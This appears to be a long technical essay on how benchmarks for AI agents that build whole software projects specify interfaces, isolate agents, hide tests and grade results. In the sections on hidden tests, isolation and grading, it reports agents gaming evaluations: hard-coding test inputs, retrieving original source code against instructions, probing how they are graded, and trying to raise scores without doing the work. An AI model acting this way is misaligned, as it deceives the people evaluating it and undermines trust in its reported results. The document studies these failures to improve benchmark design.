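| PRD only | Supplied | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The public interface is the agent's own decision only in the last row, which is also the row where ordinary automatic tests stop working.

### Why tests need names

Tests call code by name, so a benchmark designer must either publish the names, which takes that choice away from the agent, or keep them secret and fail correct projects that use different ones. Contracts, visible tests and documents full of signatures are all ways of publishing the names. Fu and colleagues write that predefined interfaces greatly simplify grading, but also that free-form development is more common in practice.

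How much a name reveals about the design depends on where in the program it belongs. An agent learns almost nothing about how to write a parser from being told that its main function is called `loads`, but the names and arguments of the parser's 50 internal functions show how the original programmer divided the problem, which was most of the design work. A test designer who has to specify some names can therefore give away little by specifying only those that a user of the software would need anyway.

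The SIR check depends on more of the program's internal structure than it needs to. Its description has a user run the model and then choose an option to calculate R0. A command that started the program and chose that option would have tested the same calculation without fixing a folder, file, class or method. It would still have fixed the option's position in the menu, but that restricts the agent less.

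Real programming work also often involves a fixed interface. Programmers who replace an old library often have to keep its function names so that existing programs continue to work, and a team that builds one part of a large system usually has to match what the other teams expect. An agent that does well with a fixed interface has therefore demonstrated a useful skill. But the result is weak evidence about tasks where no interface exists yet, because designing one that other people will find clear and can still use after the software grows is a separate skill that the test doesn't require.

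Designers can also take names out of a document after writing it. For the experiments in *Repo0*, two software engineers revised the task descriptions of RepoCraft, a benchmark based on six Python projects, including pandas and Django. They removed clues about each repository's structure, hints about its architecture and details of individual functions, but kept the functional requirements. The agent then has to make those design decisions itself. But tests that call particular functions can no longer run unless a person or a model first matches those functions to the agent's own. PRDBench's free development has the same problem. Its judge agent rewrites the checks to suit each project, so the score depends partly on how well the judge rewrites them.

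### Testing only from the command line

ProgramBench avoids most of the problem by testing finished programs from the outside. A command-line program already has a public interface: the commands a user types, the text and files the program produces, and the exit code that indicates success or failure. Tests can use that interface regardless of how the source code is written.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues built 200 tasks from open-source projects that each compile into a standalone program. They kept the program, its user documentation and a few files that an agent could not reasonably create, such as test images. To produce the tests, a coding agent tried many inputs on the original program and recorded the results. The researchers discarded any test that the original failed or that a dummy program passed, which left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. On a sample of 100 projects,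 these tests ran an average of 80% of the original's lines of code, compared with 57% for the projects' own tests.

Requiring exact output is stricter than most requirements documents could support, since no document specifies every space and error message. It is reasonable in ProgramBench because the agent can run the original program and see its output. An audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option missing from the documentation.

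None of the nine models tested in May 2026 fully solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. As with RepoZero, much stronger models have appeared since. The study's observations about design may be more useful than its scores, because ProgramBench is one of the few benchmarks that leave the code's structure entirely to the model.

The models were free to design the structure of their code, but they did rather little designing. Yang, Lieret and colleagues compared the models' code with the originals, using only solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests. The typical solution had three code files and 1,173 lines, compared with 15 files and 3,068 lines in the original. It also had fewer functions, which were usually longer. Missing features must account for some of the difference in length, since a solution could omit a quarter of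 the tested behaviour and still be included. They are less likely to explain why 60% of the solutions had three files or fewer. GPT 5.4 wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it.

The models may also have chosen languages poorly when given the choice. When the researchers prohibited the language of the original, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2 percentage points. A restriction should not help a model that had already chosen well. Yang, Lieret and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably judge which language suits a task and their own abilities, though the result comes from a single comparison.

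A ProgramBench score does not measure how hard the code would be for another person to work on. The tests also do not measure speed, memory use or disk space, so a solution could be many times slower than the original and still count as correct.

Command-line testing also limits which software a benchmark can include. Several of Zero2Repo's projects are libraries, which are meant to be used by other code. A typed command cannot directly reproduce normal uses such as passing a converter to a parser, catching a particular type of error or keeping an object in memory between calls. A designer could test these uses by writing a small program around the library, but that program would have to call the library's functions by name.

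The original program also determines part of the design, so Yang, Lieret and colleagues' statement that the model makes every software design decision is accurate only for the program's internals. The agent does not choose the commands, the names of their options or how the program responds to a mistake, because the tests require these to match the original. An agent that receives only a PRD has to make these choices itself, including in cases that the PRD's writer never considered.

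## How much a supplied structure helps an agent

Deleting a scaffold takes away both a design and a set of names. If the score then falls, the agent may have designed the software badly, or it may have designed it well but used different names from the tests. Researchers can start to separate these causes by changing only what the agent receives and keeping the task and model fixed.

### One program, seven specifications

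Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2026) started each experiment in *Skeleton Coding* with a finished program. They derived a specification from it, hid the program, and asked an agent to rebuild it from a task description and that one specification. They ran four models in the same harness: GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM 5.2.

Some of the specifications describe only what a user of the program would observe, while others also describe its internal structure. The table shows the main types, with examples adapted from the paper's invented module `booklend`, which tracks a library's books.

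| Specification | What it adds to the task description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Nothing | |
| Behaviours | Individual cases in words | After a loan of 2 copies out of 5, 3 are available |
| Tests | The same cases as code | `assert library.available("poems") == 3` |
| Prose design | A document about the architecture | The class `Library` holds all the lending data |
| Function stubs | Modules, classes and signatures, without function bodies | `def lend(self, title: str, copies: int) -> bool` |
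| Local contracts | Stubs, plus conditions for each function | If `lend` returns true, the available copies fall by `copies` |
| Global invariants | Local contracts, plus rules that span several functions | Available and lent copies always add up to the copies owned |

The last three are code skeletons. Golatkar and colleagues tested them on 35 problems from SlopCodeBench (SCBench), 20 ProgramBench tasks, and SDDBench, their own benchmark of 13 renamed public Python libraries (Click, for example, became CLIForge).

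On SDDBench, agents given only the task description passed an average of 29.0% of the tests, and the best skeletons raised this to 74.2%. On SCBench, the average rose from 71.7% to 89.2%. No purely behavioural specification added more than 9.4 percentage points on either benchmark. Function stubs alone raised the SDDBench average to 66.4%, so most of the gain there came from signatures and short descriptions rather than contracts and invariants.

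Describing the architecture in prose helped agents less than giving them code. For nine of the projects, the researchers wrote five versions of an architecture document, each fuller than the last. Compared with the task alone, the documents raised the agents' average from 61% to 71% on SCBench and from 40.1% to 52.8% on SDDBench. They also made the input four to seven times longer, and every version did worse than the best skeleton on the same projects.

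ProgramBench is a harder test of the idea, because the agent can already learn the program's behaviour by running the original. Adding a skeleton with local contracts still raised the average score from 64.0% to 70.9%, and global invariants raised it to 73.7%. Agents without a skeleton scored lower than agents with a skeleton and only 20 queries, even when they received up to 160 chosen examples or could query the original without limit.

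Skeletons helped the small models most. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 21.1% to 79.5% on SDDBench and from 67% to 90% on SCBench. That put it within 5.0 to 8.2 points of the best results from GPT-5.6 Sol, at a fifteenth to a twenty-sixth of the cost. On average, the gap between small and large models shrank by about half. The cost figures leave out writing the skeleton, which in these experiments came from an existing program. Someone who commissions new software would have to design the skeleton themselves or have a large model do it.

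A benchmark designer can't assume that extra correct material makes a task easier. When Golatkar and colleagues added more contracts to the best skeleton, pass rates fell, especially for the smaller models. The added contracts were all correct but very detailed. *VeriContest* (2026) reports a similar effect on programming-contest problems in Rust. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95.43% of them from a plain-language description, but 80.62% when it also received a formal specification in Verus, a language for proving Rust programs correct. Unfamiliar notation may explain that drop better than length does.

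### Why structure might matter

Golatkar and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the agent's chance of success. Let G be the set of programs that the user would accept, D the tests that the agent receives, and S a structure, meaning one way to divide the program into data types, modules and functions. If the agent chooses the structure, its chance of success is

p(G | D) = Σ_S p(S | D) × p_S(G | D)

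Here p(S | D) is the probability that the agent chooses structure S, and p_S(G | D) is the probability that it then writes an acceptable program within that structure. The sum covers every structure the agent might choose.

Suppose an agent can choose between only two project structures. It chooses a clumsy one 80% of the time and succeeds with it 30% of the time. It chooses a good one the other 20% of the time and succeeds with it 90% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 42%. If the user supplies the good structure, the chance rises to 90%. If the user supplies the clumsy one, it falls to 30%. A supplied structure therefore helps only if the agent does better with it than it does on average with the structures it would have chosen.

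The structure also affects how many tests a user needs. Golatkar and colleagues prove this with a function that takes d bits and returns whether an odd number of them are 1. With d = 10, there are 1,024 possible inputs. One structure computes the right answer but has room for a special case that reverses the answer for a single input. It allows 1,023 faulty programs, each wrong on a different input. Each test can eliminate only one of them, so the user needs 1,023 tests to be sure the program is right.

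In the other structure, the program decides separately for each bit whether to count it. A test in which only the third bit is 1 shows whether the program counts that bit, so ten tests, one for each bit, are enough. Both structures allow exactly 1,024 programs and differ only in how much each test reveals.

A user who prepares those ten tests may still get the structure with the special case, where 1,014 programs pass all ten tests and only one of them is right. The tests also don't steer the agent towards the structure they suit. If the two structures are equally likely at the start, the odds after a program passes all ten tests are 1,014 to 1 in favour of the structure with the special case, because the tests eliminate so few of its programs.

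The other proof concerns intermediate results that a user can't see. A program has n stages, and each stage combines one new input bit with one bit from the stage before. The correct program always outputs 0, while a faulty one outputs 1 for exactly one sequence of input bits. With n = 10 there are 1,024 sequences, and a user who sees only the final output has to try them all to be certain. If the program has an even chance of being correct at the start, 90% confidence still takes 911 tests. A skeleton lets the user test each stage separately. Each stage has two input bits and so four possible inputs, which means 40 tests cover all ten stages.

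These constructed cases show that such large differences are possible, not that they are common. Golatkar and colleagues note that a long chain of stages isn't always hard to test. If every stage preserves the difference between a 0 and a 1 from the stage before, 11 end-to-end tests are enough for ten stages. Both proofs assume particular probabilities for the faulty programs, and a real agent has little reason to write a program that fails on one arbitrary input.

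The proofs also concern the number of tests needed to guarantee an exactly correct program, while the experiments measure the share of tests passed. A program with the special case is right on 1,023 of 1,024 inputs, so its pass rate would be almost perfect. A faulty program in the supposedly better structure is wrong on half of all inputs. The theorems therefore can't explain why the average on SDDBench more than doubled. They are more relevant to solve rates, because a single failed test fails the task.

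They do suggest a weakness in hidden tests that come from an existing project. Programmers tend to test the places where their design could go wrong, and another design can go wrong elsewhere. Suppose the original parser handles every decimal number in one function, and its tests include only a few typical numbers. An agent might write separate code for numbers with exponents, such as 1e5, and make a mistake there that no test catches. A perfect score is then weaker evidence that the agent's program is correct than that the original is.

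### Structure or names?

The skeletons came from the reference programs, so they contain the names used in those programs. If the evaluation tests call code by those names, a skeleton can raise an agent's score even if the agent would have produced an equally good design without it.

According to the appendix of *Skeleton Coding*, the task-only agents received some of the names. Their task description was a README, the introductory page of a software project, which covered the features and the public API. The `booklend` README includes the class name `Library` and the methods `lend(title, copies)` and `available(title)`. It omits how to create a `Library` object, what `lend` returns, and which error an unknown title should cause. A full skeleton with contracts supplies all three. The `booklend` README is only a short illustrative template, and the real READMEs may have been more complete.

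Public names probably do not explain most of the gain. Behavioural tests call the public API, so an agent can read from them how to create objects and what the functions return, yet they added no more than 9.4 points. Internal names could still contribute. SDDBench grades with an evaluation suite for each library, and Ding and colleagues observed that projects' own tests may call private helpers. If some SDDBench tests also do this, only the skeletons would have given the agent the names it needed.

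ProgramBench avoids this problem because its tests only run the finished program, so the gain can't come from matching internal names. That gain is between 6.9 and 9.7 points, much smaller than the 45 points on SDDBench. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because ProgramBench agents can also learn about behaviour from the original program, which leaves them less to gain from a skeleton. Even the ProgramBench skeletons contain more than structure, since they include contracts describing what each function should do and are written in the original's programming language.

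Memorization could also have inflated the SDDBench gain. The libraries may have been in a model's training data, as may Zero2Repo's renamed projects, and hundreds of original signatures would probably help the model recall Click's source code more than a README would.

The paper comes from AWS Agentic AI, a group at Amazon Web Services, which also has an interest in the outcome because it sells Kiro, a tool for programming from detailed specifications. This makes results from other groups more valuable, though it is no reason to doubt the numbers.

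*The Code of Theseus* (Sas, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test, because every agent received the names of all the modules, classes and functions that the tests import. The agents rebuilt 29 Python libraries from Commit0. Each agent received these names in a contract, along with a statement of the library's purpose and 30% of the tests. The other 70% stayed hidden for grading. In half of the runs, agents also received requirements and an architecture document, which a model had written from a map of the original code's dependencies.

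When the names were the same, the extra documents made little difference to correctness. The agents passed 33.7% of the hidden tests without them and 35.8% with them. This gain of 2.1 points could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 5.8.

The documents changed how the agents organised their code, although the agents did not pass noticeably more tests. Sas and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each library, counting only the modules that the contract did not name. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the agent's modules that also exist in the original with the share of the original's modules that the agent recreated. The average rose from 0.54 to 0.63, and 17 of the 24 libraries with such modules moved closer to the original design.

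This doesn't refute the results from *Skeleton Coding*. The agents used all of their 1,000 steps in 69% of the runs and passed only about half of the tests they could see, so many may have run out of steps before a better design could help. The documents were also weaker than a skeleton. They were in prose, which did worse than code in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments too, and they named only 30% to 45% of the modules missing from the contract. When a model graded a larger sample of such documents for correctness, those written by one model averaged 3.0 out of 5 and those written by another averaged 2.4. A precise skeleton with a contract for each function might have helped more. But the experiment does show that a design document shouldn't be expected to help much once the agent knows which names the tests import.

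An older comparison shows how much those names can help. In *RealBench*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write 61 small Python projects from requirements and two kinds of diagram. Package diagrams show the modules and their dependencies, while class diagrams add every class with its attributes and method signatures. When models wrote the code file by file, the average pass rate was 16.34% with both diagrams and 3.60% without the class diagrams.

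Li, Deng and colleagues conclude that detailed design is very important for generating whole projects. But their tests call individual functions and methods, so a model without the class diagrams had to guess many of the signatures. In one example, the model wrote functions that looked like they worked, but it didn't include `directory_to_markdown`, which the original had. The experiment can't separate the drop caused by such mismatches from the drop caused by worse design. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, also wrote the code from prompts and couldn't run it to correct mistakes.

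In *Closing the Loop*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) varied the structure using RepoCraft, where exact names matter less because the grading adapts the tests to the names the agent chose. GPT-5 mini rebuilt the machine-learning library scikit-learn from a graph the researchers had extracted from the original code. The graph describes what each part does and records details such as its type and file path. With the full graph, the pass rate was 82.8%. It fell to 74.1% without the details for functions, and to 65.3% without the details for files as well. An agent that worked from the official documentation reached 55.6%.

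The drop from 82.8% to 65.3% is some of the better evidence that structure itself helps, although it comes from one project and one model. Familiar names may also have made it easier for the grading model to find the right function to test. The comparison with the agent given the documentation is less reliable, because part of the difference may come from when each system stopped. That agent stopped when it judged itself finished and wrote about 12,000 lines, while the system with the graph continued until it had processed every part and wrote about 97,000.

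### When the agent writes its own plan

All of these structures came from a finished program, which a customer with a new idea doesn't have. An agent could instead write the structure itself before coding. In *RPG*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system, ZeroRepo, that does this.

To decide what the software should do, ZeroRepo searches a catalogue of about 1.5 million software features for ones that fit the request and groups them into modules. It then assigns the modules to folders and files, decides what data should pass between them, and designs the functions and classes. The result is the Repository Planning Graph, whose nodes range from whole modules down to single functions and whose links show which parts depend on which. Once the graph is complete, ZeroRepo writes the code, starting with the parts that others depend on. It writes tests for each function and has up to eight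 attempts to fix a function that fails them.

On RepoCraft, ZeroRepo covered 81.5% of the original projects' feature categories and passed 69.7% of the tests. Claude Code, the best of the other systems, covered 54.2% and passed 33.9%. The original projects passed only 81.0% of the tests under the same grading, so ZeroRepo's pass rate was closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

ZeroRepo used o3-mini, while Claude Code used Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenHands, another harness, passed only 5.1% of the tests with o3-mini, so the model wasn't the reason for ZeroRepo's lead. But besides the plan, ZeroRepo also had the feature catalogue and its own procedure for testing and repair. On the scikit-learn task, ZeroRepo's coverage after 30 rounds of planning was 87.2% without the catalogue and 95.7% with it, compared with 59.6% for Claude Code. The catalogue therefore explains only a small part of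 the lead on that task.

*Repo0* comes closer to isolating the effect of the plan. Each system in its experiments designs the architecture in its own way, and then the same procedure writes, tests and repairs the code. Before coding begins, Repo0's own method links each component to the requirements it serves, splits components that serve unrelated requirements, and merges those whose requirements overlap. On the three projects in the main results, with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, its test pass rate was 7.61 to 29.74 percentage points higher than that of ZeroRepo's planning graph.

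Part of that lead may come from the requirements that Repo0 attaches to each component, which the model can consult as it writes the code. But the design seems to matter too, because pass rates fell by 8 to 13 points when the researchers switched off the revision of the architecture. On one of the projects, a statistics library, they also let GPT-5 mini reorganise the design without the rules for splitting and merging. In that test, the model could carry out a redesign but was poor at judging when to stop, and beyond one round it made the results worse by dividing the program into smaller and smaller pieces.

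Stronger models may need this help less. In a further experiment by Golatkar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on 20 ProgramBench tasks over eight rounds and learned of new failed tests after each round. In one version it kept only its code between rounds, and in the other it also wrote and maintained its own skeleton. The error rates ended up similar, but the agent with the skeleton ran the original program 32% fewer times. The large gains from ZeroRepo and Repo0 came from older or smaller models and may not carry over to current ones.

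### What each kind of score measures

A score with a skeleton measures how well an agent can implement someone else's design. In the formula, it depends on a single term, p_S(G | D). Without a skeleton, the score depends on the whole sum, so it reflects both the design the agent chooses and how well the agent implements it. A low score could then mean that either the design or the implementation is poor.

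In these studies, the difference between an agent's scores with and without a skeleton would be too large to use as a measure of its design ability, because the skeletons also supply names, descriptions of behaviour and perhaps a reminder of code the agent saw in training. A fairer comparison would give all agents the same requirements and interface contract, and give only some of them the internal structure. Zero2Repo, by Yang, Shi and colleagues, already provides the version without a skeleton, and PRDBench's main mode is somewhere between the two.

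Even a fair comparison would measure design only through its effect on how the program behaves. The agents in *The Code of Theseus* organised their code differently when they had the architecture document, but passed about the same number of tests. A small gap between scores with and without a supplied structure could therefore mean that the agent designs well, or that almost any design would pass the tests.

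Skeletons help small models most, so a benchmark that supplies one can make a cheap model look almost as good as an expensive one. That result is useful to a team that already has a detailed design and wants it implemented at low cost, but it could badly mislead a customer who has only a requirements document.

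## Running the agent and keeping the answers from it

In a Zero2Repo run, the agent first builds the project in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. A program then tests the project in a second container, which the agent never enters. The rules for each phase affect whether the score reflects the agent's own work.

### The starting environment

The first container has an empty project folder, the language tools and the packages the project needs. Yang, Shi and colleagues give every agent the same instructions, apart from the build rules. They tell the agent where to find the PRD and the interface contract and how to submit, and warn it that hidden tests will decide the result.

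Supplying the packages gives every agent the same versions and leaves more of the session for programming. But it also makes a design decision for the agent, which can guess from the packages how the original worked. *ICAE-Bench* instead gives agents network access and lets them install whatever they need. The evaluation container starts clean, so they must also write a script that repeats every installation. If the agent leaves out a step, the project works during the session but fails in the evaluation. This tests a skill that programmers need, though a failed download can spoil a run.

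### Visible and hidden tests

Zero2Repo's agents never see the acceptance tests, which would help them find their own mistakes. In the *NL2Repo-Bench* experiment that let Claude Sonnet 4.5 read all the tests, the gain depended on the size of the original project:

| Original project | Pass rate, tests hidden | Pass rate, tests visible | Complete projects, hidden → visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 lines | 51.8% | 73.2% | 1 → 9 |
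| 1,500 to 4,000 lines | 44.5% | 67.5% | 1 → 7 |
| Over 4,000 lines | 25.1% | 35.6% | 1 → 2 |

On the largest projects, knowing the tests was clearly not enough.

An agent may write code that handles the tested cases and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 tasks that range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may need both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. In place of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line program with the test inputs hard-coded.

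Among the worst runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a sign that agents were gaming the tests, but some of it is probably ordinary failure, since combining features is harder than writing each one separately.

Two benchmarks with other kinds of task also show how much visible cases can overstate an agent's performance. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to add rules to video games and let them try one example scenario. When the researchers regraded a sample of the solutions on that scenario alone, 418 of the 488 that had failed the full evaluation passed. In *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of long engineering tasks, agents scored 18 points higher on visible cases than on hidden ones. The gap differed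 between models, so grading on visible cases would also have changed the ranking, moving Gemini 4 Argon from eighth to fifth.

### Keeping the original program out of reach

Agents could download Zero2Repo's original projects instead of writing their own, so the benchmark blocks code-hosting sites and prevents package installers from installing the original package. After submission, it scans for code that imports the original. If it finds any, the agent gets one chance to fix the problem, without seeing any test results.

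The instruction also forbids agents from relying on an equivalent program that comes with the language. This matters for Tomlparse because Python has included a parser based on tomli, the original project, since version 3.11. An agent may therefore be able to find a working answer offline.

Instructions alone don't stop agents from looking up answers. Yang, Lieret and colleagues ran ProgramBench with open internet access and a prompt that prohibited cheating. A panel of nine judging models flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly for looking up source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so reading the logs afterwards isn't a reliable fix either. The benchmark now blocks the internet by default.

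Open network access can also raise scores. Che and colleagues let five combinations of model and harness use an open network on the 23 tasks set in larger game projects. Four retrieved the original source code and scored higher than in their sealed runs. Chance may explain part of the increase because there were so few tasks, but the researchers found directly copied code in the runs they inspected.

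A list of blocked sites and packages covers only what its writers thought of, and Yang, Shi and colleagues found during validation that one of their lists lacked an entry. *SWE-Chain* (2026), which tests package upgrades, also blocks selected sites and disables web search and package installation. *GameLogicBench* blocks every connection except the one to the model, which is easier to check than a list. By contrast, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found no benchmark in its survey that enforced isolation at the network level, and SWE-bench lets whoever supplies the harness decide whether to enforce it.

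A designer can give agents access to documentation by supplying a saved copy of the web. In *OWE-Bench*, agents could search a snapshot dated 1 October 2026 but could not download code or packages. Five models scored almost the same on the benchmark's tasks with and without the search tool.

Zero2Repo's network rules also protect its hidden test suites, which are released on GitHub, according to its reproducibility statement. An agent that could reach those files could read the tests. Future models could also be trained on them.

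An original project passes its own tests, so copying may first show up as a sudden jump in complete solutions. *NL2Repo-Bench* placed no extra constraints on the environment, and its main harness included a tool for fetching web pages. Its best agents completed at most five of the 104 projects, so they can't often have copied a whole original successfully. A more capable agent might do so more often in the same environment.

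The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had tried to find out how they were being graded, so test designers have to check that their isolation works.

### Submitting and grading

Zero2Repo requires a submission file to distinguish a project the agent considers finished from one it abandoned, but an agent that forgets to create the file gets no credit for its work. Nineteen of the 306 runs ended without a submission, and two models, Step 5 Preview and Seed 2.1 Turbo, accounted for 14 of them.

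*NL2Repo-Bench* is more lenient and can give credit for unfinished sessions. GPT-5 did not signal that it had finished in 84.5% of its tasks, often because it had stopped to wait for a user's reply. It still averaged 21.7%, although it could have averaged at most 15.5% if only the other tasks had earned credit. Zero2Repo's rule would have given all the unfinished sessions zero. That rule suits a test of whether an agent can deliver software unattended, but the lenient rule gives a better idea of how much working code the agent wrote.

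After a valid submission, the runner copies the project folder into a fresh offline container and runs the hidden tests there. The copy leaves out settings that existed only during the session and anything installed outside the folder. A project that depends on them may fail nearly every test, whereas an ordinary programming error usually causes fewer failures.

The fresh container also prevents the agent's changes to its own system from affecting the grader. *OWE-Bench* uses a similar separation. Cole and colleagues checked 2,912 runs and found that in 38 of them (1.3%) the agent had tried to raise its score without doing the intended work. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score.

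Zero2Repo gives agents no test results and no second attempt after grading. PRDBench's second round imitates the bug reports that programmers usually get. But each report reveals more about the hidden tests, until they are little different from visible ones. In *SpecBench*, agents repeatedly revised their programs using the results of the visible tests. The gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests persisted, and in the worst runs it often grew. A benchmark that offers feedback therefore needs a separate set of tests for the final grade.

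### Limits on time and turns

Zero2Repo allows two hours for building the project and another two for testing it. The first limit controls the cost of an agent that makes no progress, and the second stops a submitted program that never finishes running. Agents reached the building limit in 28 runs. Ten of those runs were by Qwen3.8 Max, which solved all six of the projects it submitted and ended one other session without submitting. Its score of 6 out of 17 may therefore reflect its speed more than the quality of its code. Speed depends partly on the servers that run the model.

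Some designers limit turns instead, where a turn is usually one response from the model and the actions that follow. The main experiments in *NL2Repo-Bench* had no turn limit, but a separate experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 under several different limits. On small, medium and large projects, its scores rose steadily as the limit increased from 50 to 200 turns, then barely changed. The model averaged about 182 turns without a limit, so its scores levelled off roughly when the limit became high enough for a typical session. That point differs between models. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns, so a limit of 200 would have cut off many of its sessions.

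ProgramBench allowed agents 1,000 steps and six hours, and they submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. However, Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks, while most models never did, so a designer should count interrupted runs separately for each model.

A time limit can affect an agent that never reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours, even though no run reached its limit and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The model apparently planned less work when it was told it had less time.

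The time limit also changed which model came first in *OWE-Bench*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points when agents had an eighth of the full time or less, but Claude Fable 5.2 led by ten points when they had the full time. Agents could keep improving their solutions to these engineering tasks indefinitely, so the effect may be smaller on a project with fixed requirements.

### How many runs to make

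The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, but Zero2Repo runs each agent only once per task, so its results can't show this variation. For example, GPT-6 Astra did better in Codex than in OpenCode, but the results differed on only five tasks, four in favour of Codex and one in favour of OpenCode. If each of the five had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time.

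Larger studies confirm that chance affects agents' scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable. Whole-project benchmarks usually have far fewer tasks to average over, so each task has a larger effect on the score. One task on Zero2Repo is worth 5.9 points.

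In *GameLogicBench*, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 62.5% of the tasks at least once in three runs but only 27.8% in all three. A reader couldn't tell from its average of 45.4% how unreliable it was on individual tasks. One task can also decide a comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single run over five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 overall and by 0.300 on one task. If the overall score is a simple average, its rival did slightly better on the other four tasks combined.

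*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated one machine-learning task 52 times with each of six combinations of model and harness. Results typically varied more between identical runs than the averages did between combinations. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The paper estimates that telling combinations apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A benchmark with many tasks needs fewer runs per task, because some of the variation averages out across tasks.

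Cost is the main argument against repeating runs. One pass through Zero2Repo with GPT-6 Astra in Codex cost about $81, so ten would cost around $800. *OWE-Bench* ran each task eight times, and its 208 runs of Claude Fable 5.2 cost $105 each, or about $22,000 in total.

### What a report should state

A report has to identify the harness as well as the model. Che and colleagues publish the harness version numbers. Zero2Repo's runner records the version too, but the public leaderboard omits it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a hosted model can change under the same name, so even exact versions leave some uncertainty.

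Someone who wants to repeat a run needs to know:

- the model, its provider, its reasoning setting and the dates of the runs
- the harness, its version and settings, and the full instruction to the agent
- the versions of the tasks and tests, the container's contents and the machine's resources
- which tests the agent could see and which parts of the network it could reach
- the limits on time, turns and tokens, and what the agent knew about them
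- what counted as a submission, and whether the agent received feedback
- the number of runs per task, how the score combines them, and how many ended without a graded project

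## Grading a finished project

Zero2Repo grades a submitted project with ordinary test programs. PRDBench uses a judge agent, a language model that uses tools to run each check in the criteria scheme and score the result. A judge agent can look at a chart or find a file that the project saved in an unexpected place, which a simple test can't do, but it also makes mistakes. With either method, the designer has to combine many results into one score, and the rule for combining them can change which agent ranks first.

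### How PRDBench scores a check

The 2026 version of PRDBench has 408 unit tests, 732 shell interactions and 118 file comparisons, slightly different totals from those of 2025. Fu and colleagues instruct the judge to award zero, one or two points for each check:

| Kind of check | What the judge does | Zero points | One point | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs a pytest command | The code breaks, or a name or argument doesn't match | The code runs but a test fails | Every test passes |
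| Shell interaction | Runs a command, with prepared input where needed, and reads the printed text | The program rejects the input or crashes before the output | The earlier steps work but the output is wrong or missing | The output matches |
| File comparison | Runs a command and compares the new file with a reference | No file appears | The file differs from the reference | The file matches |

A check that takes more than a minute scores zero. A crash after the correct output doesn't matter unless the check requires a clean exit.

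One file comparison in the judge's instructions checks a chart of a function that should rise steadily from 0 to 1. The judge first deletes any old copy of the picture, so that a leftover file can't earn points, and then runs the drawing command. It sends the new picture to a model that can read images, which reports that the curve doesn't rise steadily. The project earns one point for producing a chart, even though the shape is wrong.

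The scoring can penalise sensible behaviour. In one check for the Huffman coding task, selecting option 3 in the main menu is supposed to open the export submenu. In an example from the 2025 instructions, the program instead displayed a message that there were no codes to export yet and returned to the main menu. It scored zero on the check, although many users would prefer this to a menu of options that can't work.

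Two of the rules also conflict. Under a general rule, a check earns zero points if any of its requirements fails, but the rule for file comparisons gives one point to a file that differs from the reference. If the scatter plot in the logistics task lacks only its legend, it earns zero points under the first rule and one under the second, so careful graders could score it differently.

The rules don't specify how to convert points into a pass rate. The 2025 version of the paper reports an average pass rate for each agent but gives no formula. The rate could be the share of available points earned or the share of checks passed in full, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose a project has 25 checks, of which 12 earn two points, six earn one and seven earn none. The project earns 30 of the 50 available points, or 60%, but passes only 12 of its 25 checks in full, or 48%. Using the share of points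 favours an agent whose programs run but often give wrong answers. A designer who uses a scale like this should publish the formula, and preferably the number of checks at each level.

### How often the judge agrees with people

The first judge, EvalAgent, used the open model Qwen3-Coder and sent pictures to GPT-4o. It graded a project in about seven minutes for $2.68, while a person needed half an hour to an hour.

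To measure the judge's reliability, two annotators graded 16 of the projects it had graded, with 282 checks in all. The judge gave the same score as the annotators on 230 checks, or 81.56%. On 43 of the 52 checks where they disagreed, one side gave the maximum of two points and the other gave none.

Agreement on individual projects ranged from 0% to 100%. Fu and colleagues suggest that a mistake on one check can affect the judge's later checks in the same project. If so, mistakes cluster within projects, and with only 16 projects, the 282 checks are weaker evidence than 282 independent checks would be.

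The judge agreed with people least often on unit tests (79.44%), although pytest prints the result and leaves little to interpret. Agreement on the other two kinds of check was only a few points higher, so chance could explain the order. Still, the low agreement on unit tests suggests that many of the judge's mistakes came from running the checks rather than interpreting their output.
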